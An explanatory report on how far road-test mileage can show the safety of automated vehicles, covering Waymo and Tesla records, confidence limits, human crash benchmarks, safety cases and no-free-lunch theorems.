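# What road testing can show about the safety of automated vehicles: learning-theoretic limits and the safety case

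## Road testing, safety cases and the claims they support

An automated vehicle (AV) has a driving system that does the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without a human driver. Several companies now run AVs as taxis, including Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet. Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September 2026, it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

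*Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) described cars that had been on Denver's streets for almost a year ahead of a launch, testing and collecting 3D data. Some had a paid employee in the driver's seat, and others had nobody inside. Nearly all of Waymo's driverless miles, however, came from other places. The developer and whoever has to approve the launch must therefore decide what a long record in some cities allows them to claim about the next one. That depends on exactly what the developer counted, on which roads, and with which version of the software.

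### From a missed object to a crash

A typical driving system works in stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where each object will move over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and a speed. Much of this is learned. To build a system that recognises cyclists, for instance, engineers adjust the parameters of a neural network on many examples until its outputs match the right answers, rather than writing a rule. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that developers use such networks widely, especially for perception.

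Engineers can test each stage by itself, but the results are easy to mistake for measurements of safety. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, take two sample claims from an earlier proposal: that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, and that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. Both claims are about the same car, but the proposal gives no argument from the detector's figure to the crash figure, and it isn't obvious what that argument would be.

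The danger of a detection error depends partly on how long it lasts. A frame is a single camera image together with the system's reading of it, and a moving car gets many frames every second. If the detector loses another car in one frame and finds it again in the next, probably nothing happens, but if it loses the car for many frames in a row, the planner may act as though the road were empty. Distance matters too, since a missed vehicle may be harmless if it is far ahead but not if it is close. Some errors do no damage. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. The car still stops if the network mistakes it for a different sign with the same meaning.

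Salay and colleagues deal with this by pairing a driving situation with the particular sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. In their example, a left turn across oncoming traffic, the relevant measure is how often the detector misses or misplaces an approaching car for long enough that the vehicle starts to turn in front of it. A detector could score poorly over all frames and well on this measure, or the reverse. Average accuracy also doesn't account for severity. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, whereas safety engineers usually calculate risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Even flawless perception would not eliminate errors in prediction and planning.

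### Rates, conditions and samples

The quantity that matters on the road is the failure rate, the expected number of failures of a stated kind (crashes, injuries or deaths) per mile or per situation, under a stated pattern of use. The pattern of use matters because the rate depends on the roads as well as the driver. Waymo estimates that, on the surface streets where its cars operate, human-driven vehicles have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Differences in how often people report crashes to the police may explain some of that gap, but differences in driving ability are unlikely to explain all the rest.

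The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer designed the system to drive, including places, road types, weather, speeds and hours. Waymo's planned boundary in Denver, for example, covered most of the city but not all of it. Limits can also be temporary. Waymo suspended rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026 ahead of severe storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

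An ODD lists the situations a vehicle may meet, but not how often they occur. The operational profile describes how often each situation occurs in actual use, as a probability distribution over situations. The ODDs for two cities can both include rain, even if one city has ten wet days a year and the other has a hundred. Here, an environment means a place or set of conditions with its own operational profile, such as one city, or one city in winter.

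Nobody knows an operational profile exactly. Abrecht and colleagues, who use "ODD distribution" for much the same idea, argue that any description of it has to be coarse, because the possible combinations of road, light, weather and traffic are practically endless. When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, for example, it adjusts the human figures for where in a city the cars drive. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

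Developers also have to separate training data, which they use to adjust the system, from test data, which they hold back and use only to measure it. Once engineers have studied a failure in the test data and changed the system to remove it, those examples have in effect become training data, and a good score on them is much weaker evidence of how the system will perform on new ones. Developers often use road miles for both purposes, which is fine for improving the vehicle but makes it harder to tell how much those miles show about its safety.

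Most of the statistics in this field also assume that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects the others. Driving data fits neither assumption well. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so the cars will tend to fail in the same places. ABC News describes an episode in which three Waymo cars entered the same active freeway construction zone, and it would be unreasonable to treat those entries as independent events. The distribution also changes whenever the season, the service area or the customers change. Abrecht and colleagues say that even an approximately i.i.d. sample of driving data is very difficult to get.

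### What 95% confidence means

Developers usually report test results with a confidence level, most often 95%. This level describes the testing method. A method that computes an upper limit on the failure rate from a driving record has 95% confidence if, over many repetitions of both the driving and the calculation, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the true rate.

Passing a test at 95% confidence does not mean there is a 95% probability that the vehicle's failure rate lies below the limit. If a hundred developers each submit a vehicle that is too dangerous, the test may still pass about five of them, even when it works as designed. The probability that any of those five is safe enough is zero. To calculate the probability that a particular vehicle is safe enough, one has to combine the test result with an estimate of how likely the vehicle seemed to be safe before the test.

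Waymo makes this common mistake when it explains a statistically significant result as meaning "we are 95% confident the result is not due to chance". Strictly, it means that such a result would be rare if Waymo's cars and human drivers crashed at the same rate. The loose wording does little harm when the gap is as wide as the one Waymo reports for injuries. It matters more when failures are so rare that the record contains none, because the conclusion then depends more on what people believed beforehand.

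### Claim, argument and evidence

Developers bring all this together in a safety case, also called an assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has three kinds of parts. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is what someone measured, tested or inspected. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually by way of smaller claims. A fragment for the left turn, adapted from the example of Salay and colleagues, could look like this:

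- Claim: in this city, on dry roads, the vehicle will cause a crash by turning left in front of a car it failed to detect no more often than a stated rate.
- Argument: such a crash requires the vehicle to be waiting to turn while another car is too close, and the detector to miss that car for long enough that the turn begins. Whether the other driver manages to brake is uncertain, so assume that none ever does. Then a limit on how often the situation arises, combined with a limit on how often the detector fails in it, gives a limit on the crash rate.
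- Evidence: fleet logs that count these turns, and recordings of approaching cars, kept out of training, on which engineers measured how often the detector lost a car for that long.

The fragment also depends on assumptions, including that the rest of the vehicle works as designed and that the logs and recordings resemble the turns the vehicle will face in service.

Salay and colleagues follow a suggestion by the computer scientist John Rushby that the steps inside a safety case should be deductive, so that the conclusion must hold if the smaller claims do. The argument then generalises from tests only at the lowest level, where evidence directly supports a claim. This makes it easier to see where an argument could fail. If the same vehicle drives in falling snow, for example, the reasoning about a left turn is still valid, but the recordings used as evidence no longer match the driving conditions.

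### Tested roads, other roads and the next version

Public discussion of whether an automated vehicle is safe tends to confuse at least three questions: how safe it is on the roads where it has driven, how safe it is on other roads, and how safe it will be with the next version of its software.

A large mileage record is most informative about the roads where the cars were tested. Waymo calculates that over its 271.3 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Flaws in the comparison seem unlikely to account for all of such large differences. The results don't cover deaths alone, for which Waymo says it has too few miles. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, estimate that demonstrating human-level fatality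 rates would take hundreds of millions of miles, even with no deaths.

A safety comparison can leave out roads in the same area. Waymo's covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still small. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. It stopped all freeway driving in November 2026, after California banned its cars from the state's freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Besides the construction zone, the department cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were setting up a blockade. Waymo said that none of the flagged incidents involved a collision or an injury. So they are not evidence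 of a high injury rate on freeways, and they don't change the surface-street figures, but those figures also did not indicate that such incidents would occur.

Most of Waymo's published results pool all its driverless miles to date, across successive releases. The company defends this as normal in vehicle safety research, and splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group to compare. The pooled results therefore cover a series of systems, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, then a safety director at the car-parts maker Bosch, argued that anyone relying on road tests alone must restart the count of miles after every change to the driving function or its environment. Both changed in Denver, where Waymo was testing a new model, the Ojai.

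Waymo says it decides whether a release is safe enough from its safety case and the tests behind it, not from its mileage record, and uses crash statistics as a check afterward. On this account, good results on the road build confidence that the same process will work in new areas. This is a reasonable kind of argument, but it is about the process, and the number of cities and releases in which the process has been tried is far smaller than the number of miles the cars have driven.

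### A dry city and a city with snow

From here on, this report uses an invented example that is simpler than any real launch. A taxi service has tested one fixed version of its software in city A, where it never snows, and now applies to open in city B. On dry roads, the two cities are alike in every respect that matters, including their streets, traffic, and the habits of drivers and pedestrians. The only difference is that 0.1% of the miles in city B are driven in snow. Neither the system's training nor its testing included snow.

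This favors the developer, since real cities differ in many ways at once. The two operational profiles agree on 99.9% of miles. Whether the other 0.1% can be ignored depends on how the vehicle behaves in snow, and the record from city A contains no snow. The service could exclude snow from its ODD and stop running when snow is on the way. It would then need evidence that it can predict snow in time, and a plan for cars already on the road when snow starts.

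Waymo is better placed than the invented service, though perhaps not by as much as you would expect from its total mileage. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles in snow, at a time when the company had more than 100 million driverless miles in total. It also describes snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, along with ice patches and roadside snowbanks, so there are fewer miles for each condition. Waymo used those miles to train the system, which limits their value as a test of it. The company's comparison with human drivers does not fill the gap, because the five areas it covers get no appreciable snow.

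The service in city A could also send cars to the mountains for a winter, train its software on the snow driving they record, and apply again. But the retrained software would be a new version, and all the miles in city A were driven with the old one.

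## What failure-free miles prove about the same roads and the same software

The miles in city A still count as evidence about the old software in city A. If the service keeps that version, and the roads, weather and traffic stay much the same, the numbers of miles and failures put an upper limit on the failure rate. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra and requires no information about how the system works.

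### From clean miles to an upper limit

Let p be the probability that the taxi has a fatal crash in any one mile. The probability that it completes a mile without one is 1 − p. If p is the same for every mile and the outcome of one mile doesn't affect the others, the probability of n miles in a row without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. To turn this into a limit, find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

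(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is tiny, and ln 0.05 is about −3. So n clean miles give an upper limit of about 3/n on p. After 300 million clean miles, the service in city A could report an upper limit of one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

This is the simplest case of a test-set bound, an upper limit on a fixed system's failure rate that is computed from fresh tests and holds with a stated confidence. The confidence here is 95% because, if the taxi's true failure rate is above 3/n, it has less than a 5% chance of a failure-free record. The developer will therefore rarely report a limit that is too low. If the true rate is at or below 3/n, the limit is correct.

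Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did this calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. At 50% confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles, and at 99% it gives about 420 million.

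### The limit after one or more failures

A large fleet will eventually have a failure, which raises the limit but doesn't make the record worthless. When failures are rare and independent, their number in n miles closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of such events. If the expected number of failures is m = np, the probability of seeing k or fewer is:

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!)

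The limit on m is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Dividing that value by n, the miles driven, gives the limit on the failure rate. With no failures, the formula reduces to e⁻ᵐ = 0.05, so m is about 3 and the limit on the rate is again about 3/n.

| Failures observed | 95% limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
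| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

The first death adds 160 million miles to the required total, and each later one adds slightly less. A vehicle must be much safer than the benchmark to have a reasonable chance of passing. A vehicle whose true death rate is half the human rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

Developers should also fix the mileage before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer could aim for 275 million miles without a fatal crash, have one, extend the test to 435 million, and continue down the table in the same way. Under any single row, a vehicle exactly as dangerous as the benchmark has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer can use all four rows, that chance rises to about 11%.

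### Why Hoeffding's inequality is useless here

Machine learning textbooks often prove their guarantees with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. It applies to any independent quantities between 0 and 1, such as miles scored 0 if clean and 1 for a failure. Over n miles, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln 20 / (2ε²).

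For failure rates near one per 100 million miles, a useful tolerance is about 10⁻⁸. The formula then requires 1.5 × 10¹⁶ miles. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the whole country would need about 5,000 years to drive that far. The exact calculation for a failure-free record gives 300 million miles, which is 50 million times less.

Both results are correct. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every quantity between 0 and 1, including the result of a fair coin toss, which varies as much as possible. Estimating a coin's bias to within 10⁻⁸ would take roughly 10¹⁶ tosses. Crash counts vary far less from mile to mile because nearly every mile has none. The binomial and Poisson formulas account for this low variance and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't, so the miles they require grow in proportion to 1/p instead of 1/ε².

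### Measuring a rate and showing an improvement

Driving without failures gives only an upper limit on a fleet's failure rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate that rate, and how far to show that it was lower than the rate for human drivers.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
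|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below this, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed, so safer vehicles must drive more miles to reach the same precision. The relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the failure count. An error of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

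The last row involves a second kind of error. Besides passing a vehicle that is no better than human drivers, a test can fail one that is better. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real improvement. If a fleet had 20% fewer deaths, a test of about 5 billion miles would have a power of only 50%, so the fleet would fail half the time. Raising the power to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement were only 5%.

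These totals fall quickly as the improvement grows. By the exact Poisson formula, a fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87% chance of passing in 578 million miles, the distance for the two-death test in the table above. People who cite the RAND study as proof that comparing death rates must take billions of miles are assuming a modest improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their vehicles. They imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million failure-free miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Waymo now drives around four million miles a week, so it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months but would still need more than 50 years for 11 billion. But Waymo drives these miles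 as a public service, which somebody had to approve beforehand using other evidence.

### The same argument about aircraft software

Safety engineers made a similar argument about aircraft more than twenty years earlier. Under the 3/p rule, testing for a target of one accident per billion hours would require three billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that the usual ways to avoid this much testing do not work either. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent,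 they should fail together far less often than once in a billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because different programmers may make the same mistake on the same hard case. Confirming that the versions fail together rarely enough would take about as much testing as confirming the original target.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much a period of safe operation should add to engineers' prior confidence. For the billion-hour target, the flying an airliner does before certification added almost nothing to that confidence.

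If someone begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t failure-free hours the probability of another s failure-free hours is t/(t + s). After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of getting through the next 10,000 without a failure is one in two, but the chance of getting through a billion is only about one in 100,000. Starting with more confidence that the failure rate is low improves the odds, but that confidence must come from something other than the failure-free hours.

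In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) noted with some disappointment that Kalra and Paddock cite neither of these papers, but he thought their calculations sound. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) agreed with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but called his own approach more realistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. Strigini also distinguished between showing that a vehicle is safe enough for mass operation and judging one that has already operated on a large scale. The airline industry can now look back on low accident rates for most large airliners, but nobody had those figures when regulators certified the aircraft.

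### What Waymo's 271 million miles establish

Waymo can now look back in the same way, at least for injuries. Its published figures imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. The Poisson upper limit for three events is 7.75, which gives at most 2.9 such crashes per 100 million miles, against a benchmark of about 21. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is therefore unlikely to be less than about 87%. Waymo reports a reduction of 95%.

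For injury crashes of any severity, the figures imply about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for the benchmark. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase that difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

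The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Some types have too few crashes to judge. For example, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with a predicted 13, and Waymo reports that the difference is not statistically significant.

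A 100% reduction in crashes can be very weak evidence of safety when few crashes were expected. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in the Atlanta area, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet with the human benchmark crash rate would average only about 1.9 serious crashes, and would have none about 15% of the time.

Deaths are harder, because Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, an unsigned web page partly for attorneys, lists one fatal collision, in January 2025. It is weak evidence, but if it is right, Waymo's record contains between one and three fatal crashes, since its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones. (Waymo leaves a crash out of that category if it can't get the police report in time, so the true count could be higher.)

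With no fatal crashes, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have given an upper limit of 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is just under the 2024 national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, a government figure that Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports. One fatal crash raises the limit to 1.75, which is above the national rate, and three raise it to 2.86. The comparison is rough, because one crash can kill several people and the national rate includes freeways. Waymo's fatality rate could well be much lower than that of human drivers, but the number of fatal crashes doesn't yet establish this.

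Safety slogans are hard to interpret because the ratio depends on the severity of the crashes counted. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's description of its taxis as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The ratio is about 19 for serious crashes and between five and six for injury crashes. The ratio for deaths alone is unknown.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles

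Tesla made a much bolder claim based on a much shorter record. In July 2026, Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised in six cities with "zero notable incidents", according to Smart Cities Dive.

If the cars drove 380,000 miles without a crash of any kind, the upper limit on their crash rate would be 3/380,000, or about 790 crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 382 with an allowance for unreported ones. Even a perfect record would therefore be compatible with a crash rate twice the higher figure. It would rule out a very unsafe vehicle, but it could not show that the cars matched human drivers on minor crashes, let alone deaths.

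The record wasn't failure-free, either. Elluswamy added that any reported incidents involved other vehicles hitting stationary Teslas. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, counted at least 17 incidents in government documents as of May and reported that Tesla had since driven another 620,000 unsupervised miles. A million crash-free miles would have lowered the limit to 300 per 100 million miles, but the formula for zero failures doesn't apply to a fleet that has had some.

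Tesla's claim depends on the word "notable", and the company chose what that word covered. Human crash statistics include the drivers who get hit as well as those who do the hitting, so excluding crashes in which another driver hit a stationary car makes the comparison unfair. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, similarly objects to saying "no fatal crashes" when the speaker means no at-fault fatal crashes. Blame is relevant to a court, and to engineers deciding what to fix. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But a developer that removes blameless crashes from its own count has to remove them from the human count too. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault.

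Critics can make the opposite mistake. In *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, Grzelewski (2026) reported Electrek's estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on about 800,000 paid miles. That implies around 14 crashes, so few that the 95% range runs from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The 800,000 miles also exceed Tesla's unsupervised total five months later, so many of them must have been driven with a human supervisor.

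A more serious difficulty is that "crash" means different things for automated vehicles and human drivers. Federal rules require companies to report even contacts that cause only minor damage, whereas most human crash data come from police reports. In 41% of the reported Waymo collisions for which the company estimated the change in speed, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, and few people would call the police about such a collision.

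### What has to hold for the count to be valid

Every limit so far depends on a fixed system, a stable operational profile, independent failures and complete reporting. Comparing the result with human drivers also requires a fair benchmark.

Philip Koopman (2025), a safety engineer, called the RAND study dated in the mailing-list discussion, partly because the first two conditions rarely hold. He noted that every software update, and every change in where and how the cars operate, may invalidate previous experience. Strigini accepted that these assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation, because a claim that fails even when every mile counts as relevant evidence will also fail when only some of the miles count. That seems right, and it means the formulas are more useful for identifying weak claims than for supporting strong ones.

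If the software changes, the formula still gives a valid limit, but only on the average failure rate across all versions, weighted by the miles each one drove. Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a failure, 3 million of them on the newest version. The average rate is at most one failure per 100 million miles, but the newest version's rate could be as high as one per million, the same limit that its own 3 million miles would give. Without an assumption about how the versions resemble one another, the other 297 million miles provide no information about the newest one.

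Frequent updates therefore leave little evidence from each version's own driving. If a company replaced its software weekly, a fleet of Waymo's size would drive about four million miles with each version. A week without a fatal crash would show only that the rate of fatal crashes was below 75 per 100 million miles, a limit over 60 times the national death rate.

The same arithmetic applies to a change in the operational profile. The record puts an upper limit on the average failure rate over the conditions in which the cars drove, but that limit doesn't apply separately to each rare condition. A condition that made up 0.1% of 300 million clean miles has only 300,000 miles of evidence, so the upper limit on its failure rate is one per 100,000 miles. None of the miles in city A were driven in snow, so the record there gives no limit on the failure rate in snow.

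Crashes are not independent when one cause produces several of them. A faulty map or a bad update could affect many cars before the company stops the fleet. If failures come in groups of three, a clean record gives an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of groups and 9/n on the rate of failures, so supporting a given claim takes three times as many miles. Larger fleets make this worse, because more cars can meet the same problem before anyone notices.

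Incomplete reporting has a similar effect. If only half of all failures are recorded, a clean record shows that the rate of reported failures is below 3/n, so the true rate could be as high as 6/n. Waymo argues that it is very unlikely to miss crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, because federal rules require it to report them and its cars' sensors detect even small contacts. This is plausible for crashes involving its own cars.

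### Choosing the human benchmark

Kalra and Paddock treated the human failure rate as a known number, which made their totals as low as possible. They acknowledged that the true rate is unknown. People don't report every crash, a single year's count is only an estimate of the underlying rate, and the rate changes over time. The national death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which raised the failure-free mileage needed to demonstrate a rate that low from 173 million to 275 million. At the 2024 rate, the figure is 252 million.

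A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver had a crash after 100. A company counts the crashes its own cars have, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the lower number makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it should.

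The correction for unreported crashes favors Waymo because it raises the human rate of injury crashes. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, a national estimate that may not fit the cities where Waymo drives. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction to the human rate for serious crashes.

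The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars with worse safety equipment. Waymo defends including everyone because it wants to measure its service's effect on present-day roads. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver might reasonably want a different comparison. Waymo says crash rates for sober drivers or taxi drivers can't be calculated because there is too little public data on how far they drive.

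Insurance data provide a partial check. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's vehicles than for human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than for human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The newness of Waymo's cars evidently explains little of the difference, though the comparison doesn't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

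A report by Impact NYC concluded that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York City's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller (2026) rejects that conclusion. Waymo's own count of serious crashes is so small that reclassifying two or three more as serious would roughly double its rate, so any such comparison needs to use the same definition of "serious" for both fleets.

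Koopman suspects that companies have an incentive to choose a benchmark that makes them look good, such as counting only paid insurance claims, or comparing driving in easy conditions with an average that includes hard conditions. A company can reduce this suspicion by publishing its benchmark and planned analysis before it has the results. Waymo says that it has done this for fatal crashes, and that it will make the comparison once it has driven enough miles to expect a clear result.

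### Koopman's critique and Waymo's answers

In 2026, Koopman collected his objections in a guide to the limits of robotaxi safety claims. Besides raising the problems of changing software and poor benchmarks, he argued that safety studies often neglect the role of remote operators, the miles that cars drive empty, and the danger to others when a robotaxi stops or brakes for no reason. He also warned that past results don't prove safety in new cities or at a much larger scale. Waymo's safety researchers have published answers to many of these points.

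Their answer about empty cars is the most convincing. A robotaxi has no driver to injure, and sometimes no passengers, so the same collision may hurt fewer people. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. More importantly, its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82%. If empty seats explained most of the fall in injuries, the fall in airbag deployments should be much smaller.

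Waymo says that its remote staff provide information in unusual situations and that an independent audit found the program in line with industry practice. That addresses whether the cars are really autonomous, but it matters more for the statistics that the record describes the cars and the remote staff together. If Waymo doubled its fleet without doubling the staff, it would be operating a somewhat different system from the one that produced the record.

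The warning about scale is harder to answer with crash rates. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn another set of oddities into real problems. A fleet of a hundred cars has to deal with wet concrete and vehicles under tow, which a fleet of ten may never encounter. Waymo replies that its cars now drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet many difficult situations. This is good evidence about situations that are common at its present fleet size, but Koopman is concerned about those that are still rare.

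He also doubts that an average crash rate is enough, even if it is measured well. Koopman and Widen call a lower overall risk than comparable human driving a "positive risk balance", and treat it as one requirement among several. They also require that a vehicle avoid negligent driving and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet could kill more pedestrians than human drivers do and still have a lower overall risk, if it prevented enough deaths among its passengers. Waymo's own figures suggest that this isn't happening with injuries, since its cars have had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

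The objection about sudden stops is only partly resolved. When another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, Waymo counts the crash, as it should. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. This matches police data, which don't list untouched vehicles either. For example, if a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the comparison with human drivers doesn't include that crash.

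## Why tests alone cannot settle untested situations

The service in city A would like to predict how its cars would handle snow, but they have never driven in any. It can only reason from situations they have handled, such as heavy rain or loose gravel. Machine learning has the same problem more generally, because engineers train a system on some examples and then rely on it for others. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern how far data alone can justify that step. The theorems show that no learner does well on unseen cases in every possible world, so success on those cases depends on assumptions about the world.

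### Two theorems about learners

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner, meaning any fixed rule that turns labelled examples into predictions, is given the correct labels for six of the kinds. There are four possible combinations of labels for the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one of these cases, wrong about both in another, and right about exactly one in the remaining two. Averaged over the four cases, its error on the two unlabelled kinds is one half, whatever the first six labels were.

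Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald restate precisely. Take any finite or countable set of inputs, any distribution over them, any learner, and any sample size too small to cover all the inputs. For each input separately, draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and let that be the probability that the input's correct label is 1. Then, averaged over these draws and over training samples:

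E[error on inputs outside the training set] = 1/2

Because the labels are drawn independently, those in the training set give no information about the label of an input outside it. That label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so either prediction is wrong half the time. The average error over all unseen inputs and all training sets is therefore also one half.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, prove a theorem that doesn't average over worlds. Let A be any learner that predicts yes-or-no labels, and let m, the number of training examples, be less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution over inputs and labels for which:

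- some prediction rule makes no errors at all, and
- with probability at least 1/7 over the choice of training examples, the rule that A learns has an error rate of at least 1/8.

To prove this, suppose there are 2m equally likely inputs. There are 2²ᵐ ways to label them, and a sample of m examples leaves at least m inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for that input and is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, its error on unseen inputs is therefore 1/2. Since at least half of the inputs are unseen, its average error over all inputs is at least 1/4, and at least one labelling must produce an error no lower than that average.

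The last step turns a bound on the expected error into a bound on a probability. If the error reaches 1/8 with probability q, the expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8. This is 1/4 or more only if q is at least 1/7. Hirata (2025) gives a computer-checked version of the whole proof in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

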